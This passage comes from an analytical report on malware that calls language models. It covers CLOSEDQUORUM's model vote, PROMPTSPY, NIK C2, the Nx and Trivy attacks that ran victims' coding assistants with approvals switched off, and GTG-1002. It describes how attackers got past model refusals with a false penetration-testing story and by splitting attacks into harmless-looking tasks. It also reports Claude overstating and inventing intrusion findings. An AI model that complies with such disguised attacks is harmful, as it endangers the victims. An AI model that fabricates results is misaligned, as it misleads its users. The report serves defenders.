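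These figures are weaker evidence about runtime model calls than they seem. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, before CERT-UA had learned of LAMEHUG. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the twelve samples as calling a model while running. Seven were versions of a ransomware family that a model had probably helped to write, and others posed as AI software or arrived alongside it. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malicious code is written, not how it executes, but it bases this on programs that didn't call a model when they ran.

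Those who take the threat more seriously mostly argue that changing code will defeat scanners that look for known patterns. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the company Exabeam, made this point in Woollacott's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* and recommended looking for unusual activity instead. Hutchins recommends much the same. The two disagree about how many organisations still rely on pattern scanning, but attackers don't need a model to exploit that weakness.

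The argument that models' output is fragile has weakened as models have improved, and an attacker who wants working code now has much less reason to doubt that a model can write it. In the April 2026 interview, Hutchins still held that attacks from start to finish required human direction. By November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) described an attack framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

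A stronger model would not improve LAMEHUG much, however, because it would produce much the same commands from the same two prompts. A runtime call is worthwhile when the malware can send the model information that its author couldn't have known in advance. PromptLock did this when it sent a list of the victim's files and asked which ones mattered. But attackers willing to copy every document, as LAMEHUG's were, don't need a model to select files. Selection becomes useful when copying everything would take too long or attract attention.

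Google's analysts are more cautious than the coverage of their work suggests. They called the technique "nascent" in November 2025 and wrote in February 2026 that experiments with AI in malware had not brought revolutionary change.

### Keys, services and replacements

The sceptics also object that malware relying on a hosted model for commands stops working if it can't reach the service. Better models don't remove this weakness. If Hugging Face cancels the token, or the victim's network blocks the site, LAMEHUG has no commands to run. An attacker can avoid this problem by writing the commands into the program.

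Attackers can limit the damage from losing an API key. LAMEHUG probably used stolen tokens, and Google's analysts describe a thriving black market in stolen API keys, so attackers may be able to replace a lost key easily. Replacement is harder when the key is written into malware already running on a victim's computer. The makers of PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to work out where to tap on the screen, prepared for this. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the makers could send new Gemini keys to infected phones through the C2 channel without reinstalling the malware.

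Malware with a new key still sends its requests to the same provider, which can learn to recognise those requests. After PROMPTFLUX, for example, Google changed Gemini and the filters around it so that the model would refuse to help with such attacks.

### Doing without a provider

An attacker can avoid the provider by downloading a model and running it on a private server, as the PromptLock researchers did. The malware sends its prompts to that server. No company receives them, so none can read them, connect them with other suspicious activity or close an account. OpenAI made both models used in the experiment but had no part in running them.

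Who runs the model therefore matters, as well as who made it. LAMEHUG also used a downloadable model, but Hugging Face ran it and could cut the attackers off.

A self-hosted model keeps the refusals it learned in training, as the larger PromptLock model showed. But the developer can't add restrictions to a copy that someone has already downloaded, and the attacker can switch to a model that refuses less often, such as the smaller of the two used in the PromptLock research.

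The attacker gives up some advantages in return. Someone has to pay for the hardware, and PromptLock's models ran on a machine with two data-centre graphics cards. The victim's computer must also contact the attacker's server instead of a well-known AI service, so the connection is no better disguised than that of ordinary malware. In effect, the server is a traditional C2 server on which a model writes the replies. This can save the attacker labour if there are many victims, but the malware still depends on the server and has nothing to run if defenders block it.

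To remove that connection as well, the model would have to run on the victim's computer. PromptLock's model ran on a separate machine in the researchers' tests, although ESET's description of it as running "locally" could suggest otherwise. The smaller model is a file of about 14 gigabytes, which would be hard to install unnoticed. Malware can also use AI tools that the victim has already installed, as QUIETVAULT did. Recorded Future found no confirmed case of malware that brought its own model. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) found in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* that very small models can write working code for narrow tasks, but still need too much computing power for widespread use inside malware.

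## Malware that lets models choose its next step: CLOSEDQUORUM

CLOSEDQUORUM's developer wrote the code for each action beforehand, and language models choose which action the program takes next. By contrast, LAMEHUG's developers decided in advance what the malware would do and used a model to write the commands.

CLOSEDQUORUM is a Windows program for stealing login details and cryptocurrency wallets. Researchers at Cisco Talos found it with CAIRN, their toolkit for tracking malware that uses AI, and *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) described it on September 22, 2026. Once started, the program needs no orders from a person or from a server the attacker runs. Instead, it queries up to four commercial models for its next step: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemini and a model from the French company Mistral.

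### How the vote works

When it starts, the program records the computer's name, processor type, number of processors and Windows version, and whether it has administrator rights. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *CLOSEDQUORUM and CAIRN Mark the First Reported Autonomous AI C2 Implant*, it includes these facts in every request, along with a list of four actions. The first action steals data by launching three theft functions at once. The second hides malicious code inside another running program, and the third maintains the implant's access to the computer. The fourth, "move", presumably stands for lateral movement, but the sample contains no code for it.

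The program asks the models one at a time and carries out the action with the most votes. If there is a tie, it favours DeepSeek's answer, then Qwen's, then Mistral's, then Gemini's (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*).

A greenhouse controller could work the same way. It asks four AI services in turn whether to water the plants, open the vents or lower the blinds. The first and third answer "water", the second answers "vents", and the fourth is down, so the controller waters the plants by two votes to one. An hour later, the first service answers "vents", the second answers "blinds", the third refuses to answer, and the fourth is still down. The vote is tied at one each, so the controller follows the higher-ranked service, which is the first, and opens the vents. If all four services failed, it would change nothing, wait, and ask again.

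CLOSEDQUORUM also waits and tries again if every model fails, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026). A single answer therefore seems to be enough for it to act. The rule for ties gives DeepSeek more weight than a simple vote would. When all four models answer, DeepSeek's choice wins if just one other model agrees.

Fetterman explains the use of four models as a way to make the program reliable, since it can still reach a decision if one service is down or one model refuses. If each failed one time in five, and the failures were unrelated, all four would fail together only once in 625 rounds. In practice, the failures would often be related, because other models are more likely to refuse a request that one model has refused, and a company's firewall could block all four services at once. The vote may not improve the decisions much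 either, since four models that read the same few facts may well make the same mistake.

### A short list of choices

A human intruder who controls a Windows computer can type any command the system accepts. CLOSEDQUORUM's developer reduced this phase of the attack to four options, one of which doesn't work. Fetterman considers the malware a useful example of how attackers can narrow a phase to a few options and let a model choose among them.

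A general model can take the operator's place because the task requires little of the operator's skill. The model only has to choose which of a few actions suits the situation, much as a customer service model decides which team should receive an email. It doesn't need to know how to extract passwords from Windows. The program can also count the models' answers, which would be nearly impossible if each model wrote its own page of code. A poor choice does limited damage to the attack because the developer wrote the code for every option and could test it beforehand.

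This design makes the malware less flexible. Capstone Technologies Group points out that the models only choose an option and supply some details for it, without writing new code or inventing tactics. If a victim's computer holds something valuable that the developer didn't think of, the program won't take it, however the models vote.

The models also receive little information to base a choice on. The facts about the computer stay the same from one round to the next, and only the process that the program should target changes. Administrator rights might affect which action makes sense, but the number of processors hardly would. One of the options, stealing data, also accomplishes the program's purpose by itself. The developer could have written the working actions into the program in a fixed order, without using the four AI companies. The vote would be more useful with a longer list of actions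 and better information about each victim, which the design doesn't rule out but the sample lacks.

### What Talos found and didn't find

Talos examined the program's code without running it, a method called static analysis. According to Fetterman, this confirmed the full details of the decision loop. The researchers also had development builds, which showed that the developer inserted the API keys when building the program. The publicly distributed version contains placeholder keys and a dummy address for Discord, a chat service, so it could not have reached the models. Talos never observed a complete run and has no confirmation that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim.

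Traces in the program connected its developer to posts on criminal forums, dating back to 2025, about credit card fraud. This makes it less likely that CLOSEDQUORUM is a university project, as PromptLock turned out to be. But TechSpot reports that Talos could not determine who created it.

Without a complete run, nobody can say how often the models would have refused, whether they would have returned their answers in the required form, or whether their choices would have been any better than a fixed order. Refusal was a real possibility because the embedded prompt is plainly malicious.

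Fetterman calls the program the "first reported autonomous AI C2 implant" in the subtitle, but claims in the text only that, to Talos's knowledge, it is the first publicly documented *Windows* implant to hand over its tactical decisions like this. TechSpot reports that when Fetterman reviewed the field about a year after LAMEHUG, there were only about nine named families of malware that used AI, some of them research prototypes. CAIRN has since found about 20 more samples. PromptLock had already let a model choose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy files, but only at one point in a fixed sequence.

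"Autonomous" fairly describes the design, which has no built-in way for a person to give the program orders once it is running, but the word doesn't indicate how much there is to decide. "C2" is only partly accurate, because the models replace the source of the orders but not the route by which results return. The stolen data would presumably go to the Discord address, in which case the attacker would still depend on a channel that Discord could close.

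No one has reported finding the program, which the subtitle calls an "implant", on a victim's computer. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, calls the findings "evidence of an architecture, not evidence of an active campaign". This seems right, so the subtitle describes a design that may never have worked.

### PROMPTSPY and the phone screen

The model in the Android malware PROMPTSPY makes smaller decisions, but there is a better reason to use one. ESET discovered the malware, and early reports described it using Gemini to stay in the phone's list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined it for a May 2026 report and found that the same component could serve other purposes.

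PROMPTSPY reads the screen's layout through Android's accessibility features, which exist to support apps for people with disabilities. It converts the layout to text and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite along with a goal. The model replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and its coordinates. The malware then simulates that touch on the screen.

Buttons sit in different places on different phones, so a tap at preset coordinates would often miss. The developer couldn't have known each screen's layout in advance, whereas CLOSEDQUORUM's models mostly receive facts that a few lines of ordinary code could have handled.

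Gemini chooses where and how PROMPTSPY touches the screen, but a separate routine supplies the goal, which isn't in the fixed part of the prompt. Google's analysts therefore think the developers intended the malware for several kinds of task. Some of its most effective features don't seem to need a model. For example, it can record and replay the victim's PIN or lock pattern, and it can block taps on the "Uninstall" button by placing an invisible layer over it. If the phone falls idle, the operators can restart the malware remotely.

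The people behind PROMPTSPY have given up much less control than CLOSEDQUORUM's developer did, because they keep a C2 channel and can change the servers the malware uses while it runs. Google's report presents PROMPTSPY as a primary example of malware that can act without human supervision, which is true of the individual taps, since nobody has to watch the screen and choose them.

They also depended on a model from Google, the company that provides much of the phone's security. Google says it disabled the assets connected with the activity and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its store. Android's built-in protection service blocks the known versions.

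### NIK C2 and the operator's questions

In Talos's next find, NIK C2, people make all the decisions. Raghuprasad described NIK C2, a framework for controlling infected Windows computers, on October 29, 2026. An operator writes a prompt at a control panel, and the implant sends it from the victim's computer to OpenAI's API. The implant waits up to 60 seconds for the answer, encrypts it and returns it to the panel for the operator to read.

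The rest of the implant is a fairly conventional remote access trojan. It can record keystrokes, steal stored credentials, take over remote desktop sessions, and lock the screen while demanding a ransom in cryptocurrency. Unlike CLOSEDQUORUM, which has no one to contact for orders, it stays in close contact with its server. If the main connection fails, a backup channel checks for new orders four times a second.

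An operator can use the model to analyse stolen data without leaving the session. Raghuprasad argues that attackers used to process such data offline, and that this delay gave defenders a critical chance to detect them. The delay may be real, but an operator could get an answer just as quickly by pasting the data into a chatbot on another machine instead of sending prompts through the victim's computer.

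Because of the detour, OpenAI sees the request coming from the victim's internet address. If the request also uses the victim's key, the operator's question could look like one from a paying customer.

Talos found an active NIK C2 server whose security certificate carried a name that also appears in the implant. It also identified at least three versions of the implant, each with added capabilities. The server led Raghuprasad to conclude with moderate confidence that NIK C2 is fully functional and more than a proof of concept. An active server shows that somebody was running the framework, but not that anyone had queried the model from a victim's computer. Even so, the evidence of real use is stronger for NIK C2 than for CLOSEDQUORUM, whose models have far more authority.

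### Effort displacement

Fetterman uses CLOSEDQUORUM to introduce *effort displacement*, the transfer of an entire phase of an attack from the operator to the system. Until now, Fetterman argues, AI has mainly given attackers speed and scale. They write phishing emails faster and produce more variants of their malware, but a person still selects the targets and directs the tools. People have limited attention and need to sleep, which restricts how many compromised computers they can handle. Software that can carry out a phase alone removes that restriction, at least for that phase.

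Malware has long run unattended. WannaCry spread between computers by itself, and ordinary password stealers can collect and send data without an operator. A model can help when the right next step depends on what the malware finds. Matt Olney, head of threat intelligence at Talos, told Wired that AI lets attackers run more campaigns and handle a greater variety of computers, according to TechSpot. But CLOSEDQUORUM is a poor example of this because it offers its models the same few actions on every computer.

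Better evidence comes from the break-in at the internet service company, where AI agents planned and carried out technical steps within minutes, and from campaigns that people directed through coding agents. In those attacks, the software had to respond to what it found in a real network. People were still involved, but each could leave more of the work to the software.

CLOSEDQUORUM would also leave much of the work to people. Someone had to write it, and someone would have to get it onto a computer, supply working keys for the models and turn the stolen passwords into money. Neely observes that an attacker can now buy some of the judgement that used to require an operator. Here that judgement is a small part of the job, and an attacker who leaves it to models gives up control. If the program reached the wrong computer, or the attacker learned that the police were watching, the attacker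 could not send it a command to stop.

### Four companies that could say no

The malware also relies on commercial models from four providers, any of which could interfere with the attack. In a passage that Decipher quotes, Fetterman lists refusals, rate limits, badly formed answers and dependence on commercial APIs among the design's weaknesses.

To stop CLOSEDQUORUM through its model providers, all of them would have to act, because one answer is apparently enough to keep it going. This makes it harder to stop this way than LAMEHUG, which depended on Hugging Face alone. Success would depend on the most permissive provider, which could well be DeepSeek, since the FBI described a lack of observable guardrails when attackers used its models in ARTEX.

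CLOSEDQUORUM is easier to notice because it sends similar requests to several AI companies, and any one of them might recognise the pattern and warn the others. Neely cautions that nobody has established what each provider can see, or whether any has detected this malware. The attacker also becomes more conspicuous on the victim's network. Many legitimate programs contact one AI service, but few contact several competing ones while also reading the part of Windows memory that holds login credentials.

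Refusals may be the least dependable of these obstacles. In August 2026, Cisco Talos reported on traces attackers had left of their AI use. It found that guardrails had given little protection and that most of the attackers had persuaded models to comply without sophisticated techniques. But a person can rephrase a refused request, while CLOSEDQUORUM fills in the same template each time. If the models refused it consistently, it could only wait and try again.

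Closing the accounts would be more decisive because the developer sets CLOSEDQUORUM's keys when building it, and the malware has no channel for human commands. PROMPTSPY's operators, by contrast, can send their malware a new key. A copy of CLOSEDQUORUM that lost access to all four models would apparently keep sleeping and retrying until someone removed it.

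## Malware that uses the victim's coding assistant: the Nx compromise

Someone has to supply API keys before CLOSEDQUORUM can reach its models, and the providers can cancel those keys. In August 2025, attackers avoided this problem by using AI assistants that their victims had already installed. They distributed the malware to programmers in compromised versions of Nx, a free tool for building large software projects. The incident is often called "s1ngularity", after a word in the names of the GitHub repositories where the malware put stolen data.

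The malware looked for the command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. These are coding assistants that can use tools and that the user instructs by typing in a terminal.

### How the attackers published their versions

Programmers install Nx about six million times a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, according to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident (Strumpflohner, 2025). Anyone who held the team's npm token, a secret string much like an API key, could publish a new version. The team stored the token on GitHub, the site where it develops Nx.

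OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, reproduces the team's timeline. On August 21, the team added an automated check on the titles of proposed changes to its code. The check had a flaw that let anyone run a command on the project's build system by putting it in a title. Someone pointed this out on X the same evening, and the team removed the check the next afternoon. But the check remained in outdated copies of the code, and on August 24 the attackers proposed a change to one of those copies, with a command in the title. The command started an altered version of the team's publishing process, which sent the attackers the npm token.

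The attackers published the first malicious versions at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on August 26. Within about two hours, they had released eight versions of the main package and several versions of related packages.

### What ran on developers' computers

The attackers started their malware with a script in the npm package that ran as soon as someone installed it. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), an early report by a cloud security company, the malware ran only on Linux and macOS. Some victims had no projects that used Nx, but their code editor had an extension called Nx Console, which installed the latest version of Nx to check its version number. For them, opening the editor was enough to start the malware.

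Ordinary code in the malware collected GitHub and npm tokens and the computer's environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep keys and passwords. The malware also checked for the three assistants. If it found one, it started the assistant with approval requests switched off and gave it an embedded prompt to search the computer and list the locations of potentially interesting files, so that the malware could steal them.

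The malware used GitHub's own command-line tool to create a public repository (a project folder on the site) in the victim's account, then uploaded the stolen data there in an encoded form that anyone could decode. Wiz's later analysis, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, suggests that the attackers chose this method because it required no servers of their own. Because the malware relied on GitHub's tool, it uploaded nothing from computers that didn't have it.

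The attackers took little care to hide the theft. A victim could find an unfamiliar public repository in their account. The malware also changed the files that run when a terminal window opens, so that the computer asked for the user's password and shut down if the user entered it.

### Four hours, and then several days

At 8:30 p.m., a user posted a warning on Nx's GitHub page. The attackers published two more versions seven minutes later, and the Nx team didn't notice the warning until 9:58. Another user had meanwhile contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions of the main package at 10:44, a little over four hours after the first one appeared.

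Strumpflohner writes that the team detected the attack because the packages lacked a provenance signature, a record of the build process that produced them. The timeline suggests that users first reported the attack and that the missing signature then helped the team work out where to look. The signature alone could not have protected anyone, because npm also let people install unsigned packages. The team has since stopped using npm tokens and now requires a person to approve each release.

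GitHub began taking down the repositories of stolen data at about five the next morning. By then they had been public for around eight hours, and the attackers or anyone else could have copied them. Many employers did not know about the exposure because the repositories often belonged to employees' personal accounts and did not appear in company logs. Wiz notified more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected.

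Taking down a repository doesn't revoke the tokens in it. On the morning of August 28, over 24 hours after the takedown, Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. Almost 80% still worked on the evening of August 29, and the figure fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Meanwhile, attackers had used stolen tokens to enter victims' accounts and make their private repositories public, which exposed more secrets. In a third wave, which began on August 31, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

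Wiz and GitGuardian published most of the figures. Wiz collected data on more than a thousand of the victims. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) draws on the company's continuous monitoring of GitHub. This monitoring preserves files that users or GitHub later delete.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First wave: extent | over 1,700 users with leaked secrets | 1,346 repositories, 1,079 of them with secrets |
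| First wave: different secrets | over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Second wave: private repositories made public | over 6,700 | 10,767 |
| Second wave: accounts affected | at least 480 | no figure |
| Second wave: secrets exposed | "thousands" of valid ones | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |
| Victims with an AI assistant installed | about 50% | 33% |

The two companies' counts are close for the first wave, but for the second, GitGuardian counted about 50% more repositories than the other company. Neither could count people whose computers ran the malware but uploaded nothing.

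### How the assistants responded

Wiz first reported that the malware had used assistants successfully in hundreds of cases, although providers' safeguards sometimes intervened. Its later analysis suggests that the technique worked much less well.

About half the victims had no assistant for the malware to use. The others often had one that could not run because the owner had run out of credit, the login didn't work or the program still required someone to approve the unusual settings. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Amazon's Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of the attempts with it failed because the tool could only look inside the current project's folder by default.

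Even when the assistant complied, in many cases it searched only the folder containing Nx and listed 14 or 15 harmless files that belonged to Nx itself, which the malware then stole.

The attackers seem to have adjusted the prompt as they went, since Wiz found at least three versions of the malware with different prompts. One version presented the search as authorised security work, which led to refusals.

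Wiz says that the assistants helped to steal data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian reports that the malware tried to use an assistant on 366 systems and that only 95 (26%) produced the requested list. These results differ more than they appear to, because Wiz seems to be counting all victims, whether or not they had an assistant. It found stolen files in 250 cases in a sample of over a thousand. If half of those victims had an assistant, up to half of the assistants produced something for the malware to upload, about twice GitGuardian's rate.

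GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, which it calls an unintentional but possibly valuable security control. Some assistants did refuse to help with what looked like credential theft. But GitGuardian's figure counts refusals together with empty accounts and broken logins, and Wiz's breakdown suggests that these faults provided a good part of the protection, which a developer could lose by adding credit to an account.

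### How much of the theft depended on them

The coding assistants probably found less than 5% of the secrets that leaked in the first wave. Wiz examined about 20,000 files that the malware had taken with the assistants' help and found fewer than 100 different valid secrets in them. Ordinary code collected most of the more than 2,000 secrets that leaked in that wave. Most of the secrets the assistants found were for AI services and cloud platforms. The first version of the prompt focused on cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency.

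The second wave depended on GitHub tokens, which the malware could take without a model. Even if every assistant had refused, the attackers could still have used those tokens to open the private repositories.

Google calls the malware QUIETVAULT. Google Threat Intelligence Group included it in the November 2025 survey without mentioning Nx. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) connects it to the Nx compromise and describes the consequences at one company.

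An employee there opened a code editor that had the Nx Console extension, and QUIETVAULT stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, intruders whom Google calls UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub account, where they obtained the credentials of an automated account. This account could deploy software to the company's Amazon cloud and create new administrators there. Less than 72 hours after the token theft, the intruders used it to create an administrator. They then copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed them.

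Wiz and Google's own threat analysts both describe QUIETVAULT's theft of GitHub and npm tokens as separate from the AI assistant's work. A diagram in Google Cloud's report shows AI helping the malware obtain those tokens, but the report's text is a better guide and says only that the malware attempted to use the assistant for its search. The worst damage documented in detail began with one of these tokens, which the attackers could have stolen in the same way ten years earlier.

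### What a borrowed assistant offers

An attacker who uses the victim's assistant doesn't need an API key. LAMEHUG depended on tokens that Hugging Face could cancel, but the Nx malware contained no credentials for any AI service. Each request came from the victim's account, at the victim's expense, so to the provider it looked like a customer asking an assistant to search the customer's own files. Closing that account would have stopped the misuse on only one computer.

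The assistant also had permission to read any file the programmer could, but this gave the attackers little advantage, because the malware ran with the same permissions and could have opened those files itself. The attackers made little use of the model's judgement. Their prompts gave examples of the kinds of file to look for, and a conventional search program could have found such files more reliably.

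The better reason to use the assistant is that its activity looks like normal work. Security software may react when an unknown script goes through thousands of files, but coding assistants do this routinely. Google Cloud treats the technique as an extension of living off the land, and Wiz says the novelty and flexibility of AI may help malware avoid detection. Neither measured this advantage, and the Nx malware is a poor test of it because other things the malware did made it easy to notice.

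However, the attacker can't control which model answers or whether it works. LAMEHUG's developers could test their prompts on the model they intended to use, knowing that every copy of the malware would call it. The Nx attackers had to write for three assistants with different restrictions, and the assistants' settings varied from one computer to the next. Wiz describes this as a loss of consistency, since the malware depends on more preconditions and can fail in more ways.

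Some of these drawbacks have probably lessened since August 2025. More programmers now have an assistant installed, and current models would be less likely to search the wrong folder. It is harder to guess whether they would refuse more often, because programmers also have legitimate reasons to ask for a list of configuration files.

### Attacks on coding tools in 2026

Six months after the Nx incident, attackers made greater use of installed assistants. On February 27 and 28, 2026, they published two malicious versions of a code editor extension for Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names five assistants the extension tried to use: Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Kiro. As with Nx, the attackers had stolen a token that gave them access to the project.

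van der Zee and Burckhardt (2026), in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, report that the added code did not appear in the extension's public source. It ran the assistants with very broad permissions and had them inspect the computer. According to OSV's *Malicious code in aquasecurityofficial.trivy-vulnerability-scanner* (2026), the prompt was designed to gather sensitive information and publish it through a GitHub repository. The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), likewise describes the assistant as the means of both collecting the data and sending it out.

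In the Nx attack, ordinary code stole the most useful tokens and uploaded everything. The Trivy attackers apparently had the assistant do both the searching and the uploading, which made their malicious code look even more like a routine request from a programmer but also meant that the assistant could stop the whole theft by refusing. The extension's marketplace removed both versions on February 28.

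Other attackers targeted coding assistants without prompting the models. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises a Google Threat Intelligence Group report of September 8, 2026 on the subject. A criminal group that Google calls UNC6780 had poisoned packages on several public registries, including npm. Its malware, Dustmaker, placed or altered files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use, where they blended in with the many files that programmers' tools create. The group also stole credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals.

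Those sales help explain why the keys that the assistants found in 2025 were valuable. Google's analysts also found a server that attackers were using to sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. The analysts expect other attackers to imitate UNC6780, since its malware is now freely available. They think programmers who work faster with AI are probably also checking other people's packages less carefully.

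In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign against cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. The attackers, whom Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and links to North Korea, posed as recruiters and persuaded employees to run a script that would supposedly fix an online meeting. According to Cornelißen's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026), they then entered the companies' internal code repositories and changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anyone who opened the project and started Claude Code after that downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives attackers continuing access. To attract less attention, the attackers named their GitHub tokens after Microsoft's Copilot.

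The program around the model downloaded what the settings file specified at startup. The download did not depend on the model following instructions planted in content it read, so refusals like those that had hindered the Nx malware could not have prevented it.

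## An attack split into innocent-looking tasks: GTG-1002

The Nx attackers couldn't control which assistant answered them or whether it would comply. An attacker with their own account can choose the model, build software around it and prepare the requests. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that had done this with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

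The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

### Who did what

GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to tools. These programs let Claude run commands on remote machines, operate a web browser and check whether an attack had worked. Several instances of Claude ran at once against several targets.

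People began each campaign by naming a target. Claude then did most of the hands-on work, and people approved the important steps. The times below come from two examples Anthropic gives.

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Chose the targets and gave Claude a false account of the work |
| Surveying the target | Listed services and looked for weaknesses | Gave general direction |
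| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested a way to exploit it (1 to 4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Authorised their use, particularly on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases, copied their contents and sorted them by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
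| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second, far faster than a person could type. Claude also took in much more text than it produced. Anthropic considers this a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data, because explanations for a human reader would have produced more output.

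The pace shows that software sent most of the requests, but not how much the attackers had decided beforehand, since an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. Anthropic also doesn't define the unit of work behind its percentages. In the two timed examples, people account for about 1% to 14% of the time, so an overall human share of 10 to 20% is plausible if it includes setting up each campaign. That share probably leaves out building the framework, which Anthropic may not have been able to see.

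People who do a small share of the work can also have most of the control over an attack. The human operators spent a few minutes reviewing what Claude had prepared over hours, then decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.

### Results that did not hold up

The attackers also had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

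Some of the model's errors are easy to catch. A program can test whether a password works without human help. Judging whether a document is worth stealing is harder to automate, because it may take someone who knows the subject to notice that the contents are already public. An espionage group that trusted the model could pass invented or worthless material to its superiors.

### The false account and the split tasks

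Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators hid the purpose of the work. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be carrying out defensive tests. Their framework also divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for a weakness or checking a password, and presented them to separate instances of Claude as routine requests.

The false account was believable because companies pay outsiders to try to break into their systems, a service called penetration testing. Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test its booking system. The tester asks one assistant which services a server offers, another whether an old program has a known flaw, and a third whether a password found in a settings file also opens the database. An intruder could send exactly the same requests about a hospital that hadn't hired anyone to test its systems.

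A model that refused these requests would be of little use to people who protect hospitals. Even a reader who saw all three together could tell only that somebody was trying to get into a booking system, as the tester is. The tester differs from an attacker in having the hospital's permission, which the model can't verify from the text.

Splitting the work limited how much of the attack was visible to each instance, and the cover story gave an innocent explanation for that part. Anthropic writes that each task looked legitimate in isolation. This is more plausible for scanning a server than for creating a hidden account on a victim's database and sorting the contents by intelligence value. A tester might copy a few records to prove that it was possible, but would have no reason to sort them by intelligence value.

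The cover story also became less believable as the campaign grew. A security firm might test one chemical manufacturer, but it would be odd for the same few accounts to test technology companies and several countries' government agencies at the same time. No single request would reveal this, but the provider can look across requests and accounts, as monitors for split tasks are meant to do. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

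### Where the plan was kept

According to Anthropic, the framework's orchestration logic contained the overall plan and determined which task came next. It recorded each attack's progress, moved the attack from one stage to the next and combined the results of many sessions. Much of this can be ordinary software, with a database of findings and rules about what to do after each result. Claude's answers still affected the course of an attack, because the framework adapted its later requests to earlier results.

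The report is not entirely consistent about this. It also says that Claude divided the attacks into tasks for other instances of Claude. Claude kept its working context over several days and wrote files that recorded the complete progress of an attack. An instance that divided up the work or read those files would have seen most of the attack.

Anthropic's statement that Claude lacked access to the "broader malicious context" therefore can't mean that every instance saw only a fragment. More probably, some instances saw the whole operation, described to them as an authorised test. Only the human operators knew who had ordered the work and what would happen to the results. If this reading is right, the attack depended at least as much on the lie about who was asking as on splitting the work into tasks.

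### Three objections to Anthropic's account

Security companies that describe an attack usually publish technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and digital fingerprints of their files, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Anthropic's report contains none, and critics complained that this made the report hard to use and impossible to check. The report also doesn't explain how the company linked the group to the Chinese state.

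Anthropic notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations. It may have had fewer indicators to publish than usual, because fingerprints of widely used testing tools would also match the work of innocent testers. But the attackers must have connected from some IP addresses, and the report lists none. Anthropic has since published more about attackers' methods in Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts, and some of the results also went into Verizon's annual report on data breaches. This helps defenders decide what to prepare for, but companies need indicators to check whether GTG-1002 was in their networks.

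Another objection is that the attackers mostly used common tools, such as network scanners and password crackers that anyone can download. Anthropic acknowledges this, but argues that attackers can now gain capability by coordinating existing tools instead of inventing new ones. The group's own programming went into connecting such tools. This is a good answer, since a method that needs no rare software is easier for other groups to copy. Because the tools were familiar, defences against them were still relevant, which may help explain why only a handful of about 30 attacks succeeded.

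The third objection, that Anthropic exaggerated Claude's autonomy, is stronger. The company calls this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", yet people chose the targets and approved each escalation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells the model and recommends AI for defence in the same report. But it volunteered the facts that most weaken its claim, including Claude's invented results. "Heavily automated under human control" would be a fairer description than "autonomous".

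### What attackers' own logs revealed

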